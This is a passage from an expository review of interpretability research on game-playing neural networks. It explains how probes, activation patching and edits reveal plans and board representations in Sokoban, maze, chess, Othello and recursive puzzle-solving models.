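The results near 100 per cent are for channels that feed almost directly into the choice of move, so they confirm how the agent turns its plan into an action but provide little evidence about the plan itself. The results for future moves are more informative. Editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. For box moves, the success rate rose only from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent, and the error ranges overlap.

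Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the probes had found a predictive rather than causal representation, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. An edit along a probe's vector changes each channel in proportion to its weight in the probe. If a probe gives equal weight to a channel that carries the plan and one that only correlates with it, half of the change goes into a channel that has no influence on the move. Either channel can support a sound prediction, so high probe accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. The figures support this explanation well for the agent's moves, but for box moves the probe was nearly as effective as the channels.

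They also explain that the agent-movement channels scored lower than the box channels because the agent relies on the movement channels only when it is not pushing a box, and the test included steps where it was. This reliance may also partly explain Bush and colleagues' success with agent routes, because in their levels the agent was walking towards the boxes when it had to choose between the two routes.

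A separate experiment tested whether the labelled channels hold the plan from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues called the 59 channels in the first three rows of the table "path channels". They set a channel's stored value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone, so the channel kept anything the network could compute in one step but lost what it had built up over several. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels.

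There are more path channels than others, which could have explained the difference, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the ablation on 37 randomly chosen path channels. The reduction was 41.3 per cent, about four times the reduction from ablating 37 other channels. Even with all 59 path channels wiped, the agent solved about two-fifths as many levels as before, presumably because it could rebuild enough of the plan from the board within a single step.

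The labels are less certain than the groups. Taufeeque and colleagues checked them with the same predictions of channel activations that they used to measure the offsets. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions. The last figure is not much higher than the 0.40 for unlabelled channels. These correlations are lower bounds, because a simple linear prediction misses gradual changes in strength and plans that the agent considered and rejected. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful to the agent, but they removed these channels only together with 16 others, so the 10.5 per cent loss could come from either set.

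Between three and six channels represent each direction of box movement, so an edit that changes only one of them leaves the others with the old value. Some of these channels cover different time spans. Short-term channels represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while long-term channels represent moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will be pushed right off a square and another will later be pushed down off the same square, a short-term channel represents the first move and a long-term channel represents the second. Once the first box has gone, a short-term channel represents the second move. The label that Bush and colleagues used covers only the next push, so it does not train a probe to detect the later one.

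The path channels may also hold part of the value information that the earlier probe failed to find. When two routes compete for a box, the one with the stronger activation at the box's square suppresses the other. To test what determines that strength, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the network, with full lengths of 13 and 7 squares. With two squares missing from each, the agent took the longer route, because its activation was stronger when the two ends met. With three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, it took the shorter. So the agent usually chooses short routes because the network completes them sooner, not because it compares their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the activations similar to a value function, which estimates the future reward from a move, but note that the activations do not fall with the length of a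 route, even though every extra step reduces the agent's reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues used the layout to test how the agent abandons a bad route. When a growing route runs into a wall, the activation at the wall turns negative, and the kernels that extend routes carry this negative value back along the squares already in the plan. If this deletes the route, making the negative value positive should protect the square next to it. They searched 512 levels for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation next to a negative square, and reversed the sign of the negative value. The planned square kept its activation in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They suggest that the reversal worked less often in short-term channels because negative values there also settle conflicts between routes and help to avoid deadlocks.

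Four more agents trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain some of the agent's behaviour. It sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and they cannot predict when. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

### Redirecting a maze agent

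Mini and colleagues had already found duplicate representations in 2023, in the maze network described earlier. During that agent's training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The decision square is the point where the routes to these two destinations separate. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

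The concept is the location of the cheese, which anyone can see in the maze before the episode ends. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked for channels whose strongest activations moved with it. They found 11 such channels among the 128 about halfway through the network.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, so the channels affect its decision. When the cheese was in the same place and only the walls differed, the move changed in 11 per cent. This control result is well above zero, so the channels must also carry something besides the location of the cheese.

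A second measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over every open square of 30 mazes. For the 11 channels, the average change was 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The location of the cheese matters for the original 11 channels and not for the random ones, but it accounts for less than a third of the original channels' effect. The average also includes many squares where the agent has no real choice, so it could hide large changes at a few important squares.

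Mini and colleagues then redirected the agent by manually setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to +5.5, at the position matching the part of the maze where they wanted the agent to go. Changing this one activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, was often enough to make the agent ignore the cheese and go there instead. The agent was easier to redirect to places near the path from its starting point to the top-right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

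The measure used to compare edits was the geometric mean of the agent's move probabilities along the shortest path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. The difference compounds with each move. At 0.647 per move, the agent would complete a ten-move path without a wrong step 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695. The agent could still reach the target by a detour, which this measure does not count.

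They also tried editing all 128 channels at once. They ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference while the agent was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese across 100 mazes, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese. The difference from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the first, as one would expect if the network stores the cheese's location as a place on a grid. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. An edit that reduces a behaviour when subtracted will not necessarily increase it when added, so researchers have to test both.

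When Mini and colleagues placed real cheese on each target square, the agent was more likely to take the direct path there than after an edit to any of the channels they had found. They concluded that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese besides those 11 channels. The edits may also have been less effective because they change only one activation in each channel, while real cheese can affect a whole patch.

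## Whether pixels, convolution or one position per square makes the difference

The two Sokoban agents and the maze agent share three features: their input is an image or is laid out like one, their layers are convolutional, and their activations keep a separate position for each square or small patch of the board. Any of these features could explain why researchers find concepts at known places in these networks. Comparing networks that have only some of the features helps narrow down the explanation, although those networks usually differ in other ways too.

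### Pixels

Pixels are the easiest explanation to rule out, because the agent that Bush and colleagues studied never received any. Its input is seven channels that mark what each square contains, and the coloured boards in the paper are illustrations for the reader.

Taufeeque and colleagues gave their agent an image with one pixel per square. The 10-by-10 board becomes a 10-by-10 picture in which each kind of square has its own colour, such as black for walls, brown for boxes and pink for targets. The network receives three numbers per square instead of seven, and it doesn't have to find the boundaries between objects. It has only slightly more to do than the symbolic agent, since it must tell the colours apart before it can treat a box differently from a wall.

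The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied received rendered pictures of the maze, and it still had channels whose strongest activation followed the cheese. So local codes appeared with symbols, with one pixel per square and with ordinary images. The labels don't depend on the form of the input either, because a program computes them from the state of the game. Pixels would make labelling harder for a researcher who had only a video of the game, because they would first have to recognise the objects in it.

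Richer images can still make a concept harder to locate, because networks often shrink them, as the maze agent's network does. Comparing the two Sokoban agents can't isolate the effect of the input format, because Taufeeque and colleagues also trained theirs for 2 billion steps rather than 250 million, used wider kernels in the encoder, and tested their edits on harder levels.

### Convolution without memory or pooling

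A DRC agent's memory and pooling step might each affect where it represents concepts, so a convolutional agent with neither is a useful comparison. A ResNet, or residual network, is a stack of blocks that each add their result to their input. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks and 32 channels to play Sokoban, using the same training scheme and number of steps as for their main agent. It has no pooling or downsampling and keeps no memory between moves.

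The two direction concepts again appeared at the matching positions. The accuracy of the 1x1 probes rose until about the tenth block for box directions and about the sixteenth for the agent's own directions, then fell. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then uses this to compute the agent's route. Edits also worked once the researchers multiplied the probe's vectors by four. For both types of level, edits to the first block were very successful, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks.

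A DRC with nine layers and a single tick showed a similar mismatch. Probes read box directions slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, yet edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan but only one changes it. Researchers can use the board's layout to choose which square to edit, but not which layer.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a nine-block ResNet, but their paper is inconsistent about what they found. They say in the introduction that this network has a causal plan representation. In the list of findings, they say that only the third finding holds for it, that the agent walks in circles to gain computing time. In the appendix, they explain that a network without memory cannot benefit from walking in circles, and conclude that only the first finding holds, that the agent represents its plan and acts on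 it.

The results in the appendix support half of that first finding. A probe that read the activations of every block at once predicted box directions with an F1 of 0.845, close to the 0.864 for the DRC, although the two scores come from different sets of levels. Probes on single layers reached only 0.639, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The appendix reports no edit to this network, so the evidence that a ResNet uses its local code comes from Bush and colleagues, who call their results preliminary.

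### A chess network that uses attention

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of the network that proposes moves, with the search switched off. This part is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so the residual stream has one vector for each square. Attention can copy information between any two squares in a single layer, whereas a 3-by-3 convolution reaches only neighbouring squares.

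Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network works out later moves before it chooses the next one. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning move and comes with the best sequence of moves for both sides, which supplied the labels. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500.

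In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they made small random changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept one that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network's. The change is then more likely to matter only to a player that calculates. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell, where a probability *p* has log odds ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

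In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, since nothing else in the input had changed. In the middle layers, the square where the third move ends became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. In the last layers, the square where the first move ends (g6 in the example) mattered most.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. The comparison is demanding because it compares a square chosen in advance with one chosen afterwards for having the largest effect among 61.

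They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often copies the information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first move ends. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, and the weight for this pair was the largest in 29.8 per cent of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

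Their third test was a probe. It is bilinear, meaning that it scores a pair of squares from the activations at both:

score = *x*ᵀ*My*

Here *x* and *y* are the vectors at the two squares and *M* is a matrix of learned weights. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), who later repeated the analysis in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the probe as working in two steps. It first uses the activations at the square where the first move ends to predict where the third move ends, and then predicts where the third move starts. Jenner and colleagues report 92 per cent accuracy on boards where Leela finds a single best line.

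These results show that a network can tie its calculations to particular squares without convolution. The code is less tidy than in Sokoban, where a 1x1 probe reads a fact about a square from the matching position. Here, the vector at one square also identifies another square, because attention has moved that information there.

Leela is an imperfect test of whether one position per square is enough, because it computes its score for a move from the final vectors at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Training therefore directly pushes the network to store information about a move at those squares, which is why Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves there. Training creates no such pressure in a Sokoban agent that flattens its grids before choosing an action.

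Leela's layers have also learned which squares are linked by chess moves. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 of the 360 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishops' moves and 29 that follow rooks' moves. Leela learned these links in training, whereas a convolutional network's links between neighbouring squares are built into its architecture.

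### What the later Leela studies add

In 83 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece. This happens in only 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this by grouping puzzles according to which moves end on the same square.

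The attention head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves end on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the opponent's reply goes to a new square, patching any single head has little effect. So even a researcher who knows where a future move should be represented can't assume that the network handles it the same way on every board.

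Cruz also tested later moves. Patching the square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some groups of puzzles and almost none in others. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still better than on a random network, so the evidence for the headline claim that Leela considers moves up to the seventh is weak at that distance. The opponent's moves are a clearer example of probes finding information that patching doesn't show the network using. Probes could find the squares of the second and fourth moves, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves.

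Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them for closer study. To see which move the network would have played had it stopped at an earlier layer, they applied its output layer to the activations after that layer. The standard way of doing this doesn't work for Leela because it rescales its activations in every layer, so they switched off everything the later layers add but kept the rescaling.

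Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three tests of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was still unusually important and the probe still worked, although the effects of patching and ablation were somewhat smaller. The late layers seemed to favour safer moves. In a general set of puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of those the network solved. When they steered the network away from safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

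Most forgotten puzzles call for a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggression should help with some of them whatever caused the mistake. Even so, a recovery rate that high is good evidence that the solution was available. The result also makes an edit's effect harder to predict, because the last layers might still choose a safer move after a researcher writes the right future move into the right square of a middle layer.

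### How far a disturbance travels

In Leela and the Sokoban agents, researchers chose a concept and looked for it at a square. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured something more general, which is whether a disturbance at one position stays nearby. They add random noise to the activation vector at position *v* and let the network continue. *A*(*u*, *v*) is the size of the resulting change at position *u*. The locality score is the share of the total change that falls in a neighbourhood *N*(*v*), which they fix in advance:

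*L*(*v*) = Σ *A*(*u*, *v*) over *u* in *N*(*v*) / Σ *A*(*u*, *v*) over all *u*

If a disturbance changes the activations by 10 units in total and 4 of them fall in the neighbourhood, the score is 0.4. The neighbourhood depends on the task. In a maze, it covers positions at most one step away along the path. In Sudoku, it is the 3-by-3 box. In ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, it is the connected object of one colour.

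The main networks in the study are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which solve such puzzles by applying small transformer modules repeatedly. Both carry two sets of activations, called H and L, each with one vector per position. They update L several times for every update of H. Miyanishi and Morimura wanted to check whether H handles the overall plan and L the local details. The table gives the scores for disturbances within H, next to the score expected for randomly chosen neighbourhoods of the same size.

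| Network | Task | Random neighbourhood | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Maze | 0.026 | 0.373 |
| HRM | Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.374 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 0.384 | 0.619 |
| TRM | Maze | 0.026 | 0.580 |
| TRM | Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.193 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 0.314 | 0.754 |

All six scores are above the random level, so disturbances in the supposedly global set of activations stay nearby more than chance would predict. In three of the six cases, though, most of the change falls outside the neighbourhood. The TRM's score is 22 times the random level in mazes but less than twice the random level in Sudoku. Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare because a larger neighbourhood captures more of the change by chance.

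The most useful comparison is between the TRM's two sets of activations, H and L. On mazes, H scores 0.580 but L scores only 0.032, barely above the random level. The TRM uses the same weights for both, and both have one vector per position, so having one position per square is not enough to keep effects local. Part of the gap could be an artefact, because a disturbance with almost no effect anywhere can look as though it has spread evenly. Miyanishi and Morimura warn about this kind of dilution.

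In a transformer, some of the locality that the score measures may come from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. The neighbourhood includes the disturbed position itself, and the residual stream carries a vector forward at its own position even if the layers add nothing to it. The score also doesn't measure what a position represents. A network could store a fact about the far corner of a maze at some other position and still score highly, as long as disturbing that position affected only its neighbourhood.

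A second method gave a different result. Miyanishi and Morimura used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and removed the features one at a time. For the HRM in mazes, L had more features with local effects than H did. Individual features and whole activation vectors can evidently behave differently.

Miyanishi and Morimura also tested MTU3D, a much larger model that finds objects in three-dimensional scans of rooms. Its positions correspond to objects, and an object's neighbourhood is the objects near it in the room. When they disturbed one object at the point where visual information enters the part of the model that locates objects, the score was 0.479, compared with 0.359 for random neighbourhoods. In the encoder that follows, attention still favoured nearby objects in all four layers, but patching single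 objects there had effects no more local than chance. The test covered only 30 scenes, but it gives a reason not to infer local effects from attention patterns.

They attribute the difference between MTU3D and the puzzle solvers to recursion, the repeated use of the same module. That is possible, but the models also differ in size, task, input and what counts as a position.

### The same architecture in another game

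Bush and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan, changing mainly the game. The agent walks through a maze eating food while ghosts chase it, and certain pills let it eat the ghosts for a while. The input is again symbolic, the training scheme is the same, and each layer has a position for every square of the 13-by-13 board.

Probes could barely detect the concept that worked so well in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues had more success with a version limited to the next 16 steps. A 1x1 probe could predict fairly well whether the agent would visit a square in that time, but they needed a 3x3 probe to predict the direction too.

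In Sokoban, by contrast, widening the probe from 1x1 to 3x3 raised the average F1 for the agent's four directions by only about 0.05 in the third layer. Bush and colleagues could not decide between two explanations of the PacMan result. The agent may represent only the visit at each position, and the wider probe may compute the direction from neighbouring visits. Or the agent may represent the direction itself, spread over several positions.

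They suspect that the labels are part of the problem. A Sokoban plan runs to the end of the level, and nothing on the board moves unless the agent moves it. In Mini PacMan, the agent seems to plan only as far as some goal, such as a pill, and to change its plans often as the ghosts approach. A label based on the next 16 steps would then match the agent's plan only roughly. They also trained these probes on far less data, about 23,000 game steps compared with 106,600 in Sokoban. Whatever the causes, a grid-shaped network with exact labels did not produce as clear a target here as in Sokoban.

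### Concepts that belong to the whole board

Layout helps least with concepts that have one value for the entire board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict their DRC agent's estimate of its future reward. Probes that read the whole board explained between 97.7 and 99.7 per cent of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer, compared with between 41.0 and 79.2 per cent for probes that read one square at a time.

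Taufeeque and colleagues then averaged each channel over the board and trained probes on the averages alone. These still explained between 95.2 and 99.5 per cent. Averaging removes all information about which square held which value, so reading this concept hardly depends on the layout. They think the probes were indirectly counting the squares that the agent will step on, since every step slightly reduces the reward. If so, the estimate is easy to read even though it has no location of its own, and the probe doesn't indicate which square to edit.

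Future actions are even harder to decode. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the whole cell state to predict what the agent would do one to ten steps later. These probes had 64 times as many weights as a 1x1 probe but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not store its plan as a list of actions.

This fits with a plan stored as directions on squares. To find the agent's fourth action from such a plan, you have to start at the agent's square, follow the directions for three moves and read the direction on the square you reach. A linear probe adds up evidence from fixed positions, so it cannot follow a path that differs from board to board. The same information can therefore be easy to read as a property of each square but hard to read as a property of the board, so the choice of concept matters as much as the choice of network.

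### Which differences remain mixed together

The comparison between convolution and attention is the weakest, because Leela differs from the Sokoban agents in almost every respect. It plays a different game, has more than 80 times as many parameters as Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC, and has an output layer that reads individual squares. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, Leela also learns to predict which moves a search has examined most, while the Sokoban agents learn from reward alone. Training an agent to imitate a search would plausibly encourage it to represent later moves.

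Having a position for each square is the only one of the three features that all the networks with local codes share, at least approximately. That makes it the best candidate but doesn't prove that it makes the difference, because a comparison in which every network has the feature can't show what would happen without it. The TRM, MTU3D and the Mini PacMan agent show that the feature is not sufficient for a local code.

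In a cleaner experiment, a researcher would pick one random rearrangement of the Sokoban board's squares before training and apply it to every input, leaving the rules, labels and number of positions unchanged. Squares that are neighbours in the game would then usually be far apart in the input. A convolutional agent would probably play worse, because its kernels combine nearby inputs while the rules depend on neighbouring squares. A transformer that learned a separate embedding for each position would face much the same problem as before, because attention can connect any pair of squares.

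If concepts still appeared at the matching positions in the scrambled transformer, one position per square would be enough for a game like Sokoban, and convolution would matter mainly because it makes the game easier to learn. If the concepts disappeared there too, something about the arrangement of the squares must also matter.

Scrambling would still leave every square with a position. To see what happens without these positions, researchers need a network whose input has no squares, such as the transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves.

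## Board games learned from move sequences

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, on lists of Othello moves. It reads tokens such as "D3", each naming the square where a player has just put a disc, and predicts a legal next move. It has a vector for each move, whereas the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has one for each square. Othello-GPT makes its prediction from the vector for the latest move, so researchers look there for a representation of the board.

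Each square's label can still be computed exactly. Two players, Black and White, take turns on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The move list doesn't record these changes, but a short program can replay the game to find what is on every square.

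Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, the next move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. A network that follows the rules this well presumably tracks the discs in some form, but it was difficult to find out which.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to label each square as black, white or empty. These mislabelled at least 20 per cent of the squares in every layer. Probes with one hidden layer mislabelled only 1.7 per cent in the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so the probes were not just working out the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

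They also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Because a nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They did this at the last token in each of five layers, since later layers also draw on information from before the edit. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12.

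In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of black or white. In their tests, linear probes reached at most 75.0 per cent accuracy with the black and white labels and 99.6 per cent with the new ones.

The first two moves of a game show why this matters. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, White has discs on D5 and E4, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first. "Mine" means a disc belongs to the player who moves next. The table shows what happens to the disc on D5. Black can turn it black by playing C5, and White can then turn it back by playing C6 or leave it black by playing E6.

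| Moves so far | Disc on D5 | Next to move | Relative label | *m* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | white | White | mine | +1 | −1 |
| C5 | black | White | yours | −1 | −1 |
| C5, C6 | white | Black | yours | −1 | +1 |
| C5, E6 | black | Black | mine | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the network stores two numbers, *m* for whether the disc is mine or yours and *t* for whose turn it is. A probe can read the relative label directly from *m*. The colour is the product *mt*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form

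*am* + *bt* + *d*

The two black rows of the table score −*a* − *b* + *d* and *a* + *b* + *d*, which add up to 2*d*. The two white rows score *a* − *b* + *d* and −*a* + *b* + *d*, which also add up to 2*d*. So no choice of *a*, *b* and *d* can give both black rows a higher score than both white rows. A nonlinear probe succeeds on the same two numbers because a hidden layer can compute their product.

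The real network has 512 numbers, and a linear probe could read the colour if one of them held the product, but the results suggest that none does. According to Li and colleagues, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time. A probe that identified every empty square and picked each disc's colour at random would therefore be right about 76 per cent of the time. The linear probes' accuracy was close to that, so they had probably learned little more than which squares were empty.

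The relative labels also suit the task better, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) make this point in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, where they used the same labels and got similar results. Both groups found attention heads that read every second move, and so pick up only one player's moves.

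Both sets of labels are exact, and a program can convert one into the other if it knows whose turn it is. Yet the model's representation of the board appeared nonlinear with one set and linear with the other. In Sokoban the researchers did not have to choose between two such sets, because only one player moves and "up" means the same thing at every step.

The linear code made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new label to the last vector in each layer. This left 0.10 errors per board when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. The method worked only when they edited several layers.

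Hazineh and colleagues found that probes can read a board state that the network does not use to predict moves. They trained smaller versions of the eight-layer network, and one with a single layer predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read most of the board from this version, but editing the board did not change its predictions in the expected way. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and failed in the last two, where the probes were near their most accurate.

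### 192 directions in one vector

A linear probe for Othello-GPT needs a separate direction for every combination of square and label, which makes 64 × 3 = 192 directions of 512 weights each, or 98,304 weights in total. The probe does not use the structure these directions have. For example, "D5 is mine" shares a square with "D5 is empty" and a label with "C4 is mine".

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that uses this structure. It learns one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each of the three labels, which they call colours. It also learns a linear map *M* that turns the network's activation vector *h* into a matrix, called the binding matrix:

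*B* = *M*(*h*)

The score for a given colour on a given square is then

score = *r*ᵀ*Bf*

The matrix *B* records which colour each square has, and multiplying it by a square's vector and a colour's vector looks up that pair. In the ideal case, *B* is the sum of *rf*ᵀ over all squares, where *r* is the square's vector and *f* is the vector for its colour.

A board with two squares shows how this works. Let the squares have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let "mine" and "yours" also have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first square is mine and the second is yours, the sum is

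*B* = [1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the first square, "mine" scores 1 and "yours" scores 0. To change its owner, we subtract *rf*ᵀ for the old colour and add it for the new one, which gives

*B*′ = [0 1; 0 1]

Now "yours" scores 1 on both squares. The second row hasn't changed, so neither has the second square.

In the real probe, Lee and colleagues used 52 numbers for each square's vector and 2 for each colour's. Two numbers are enough for three colours because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the three scores. One of the two main directions among the colour vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the two players. This probe has 56,582 weights, a little over half as many as the linear one. Both reach about 99 per cent accuracy.

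To edit the network, Lee and colleagues calculated the change in *B* for each square they wanted to alter, added these changes, and converted the sum back into a change in the activations. They tested this on 1,000 boards and found almost no errors, even when they altered several squares at once. Ordinary linear probes did equally well, so these results are not evidence that the new probe is better. The researchers also tried many edit strengths for each test board, so the low error rate shows that a suitable strength usually exists, but a single strength may not work for every board.

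Compression gives better evidence of shared structure. If the square vectors had 64 numbers each, the probe could give every square its own slot and would be equivalent to the linear probe. They have only 52, so squares must share slots. A standard compression method that ignores squares and colours reached only 85 per cent accuracy with the same number of weights, and needed about 50 per cent more weights to reach 99 per cent.

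The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although the network was not given that layout. About 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variation in their vectors' similarity. Some of this comes from the game, because neighbouring discs often have the same owner. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, distance still explained 24 per cent of the variation.

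The researchers' probe shows that the 192 directions can be factorised into square vectors and colour vectors. Othello-GPT itself may or may not multiply these vectors together, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

In Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, the same direction represents "right" at every position, and each position corresponds to a square, so a probe with 160 weights covers the whole board. In Othello-GPT, a probe reads every square from the same position, so the direction has to identify both the square and its contents. The factorised probe recovers some of the reuse that convolution provides, since all 64 squares share the same three colour vectors. But most of its weights (53,248) are in the map *M*, which locates each square's representation in the network.

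### Mazes written as lists of connections

Transformers that solve mazes are a second case, with walls and routes more like those in Sokoban. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) described each maze as a list of connected pairs of neighbouring squares, for example (1,2) and (1,3), separated by semicolons. The pairs come in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the network has to write out the shortest path. Each square has its own token, but the tokens themselves don't indicate which squares are close together.

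Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a representation of the maze at the token that marks the start of the path, by which point the network has read the whole list. For each square, they trained four linear probes, one per side, to predict whether that side had a wall. In their best model, the probes were most accurate at the second layer, at over 90 per cent, and their combined predictions reproduced most of the maze. Some of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the particular maze, because the outer walls are always there and account for 24 of the 144 labels in a 6-by-6 maze.

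The best model found the exact shortest path in 82.4 per cent of 6-by-6 mazes with forks. A model trained only on mazes without forks did so in 24.2 per cent and never developed a clear linear map. During training, the best model's map became easier to read at about the time its performance improved most. However, other models solved mazes fairly well without a map that linear probes could find. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also did not edit the map to test whether the network used it.

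Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found where the model starts to build its map of the maze and tested it. Each connection is written as four tokens: a square, a connecting symbol, another square and a semicolon. In the first layer, some attention heads attend from the semicolon to the two squares, which are one and three tokens earlier. The semicolon's vector can then represent the whole connection.

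This gives each connection a place in the network, but that place varies between mazes. The list is in random order, so the semicolon for the link between (1,2) and (1,3) might be the fifth in one maze and the thirtieth in another. A program can still find the semicolon because it always comes directly after the two squares.

To find out how these vectors represent connections, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on them and used decision trees to pick out the features that indicated each connection. They studied two networks that track token order differently. One, nicknamed Terry, uses rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens, and has a single feature for each connection. The other, Stan, has a learned vector for each position in the sequence and represents each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one that appears at semicolons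 in general. Spies and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed because a single direction would change both features together.

The attention heads and the features matched. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without that connection, the feature for that connection changed.

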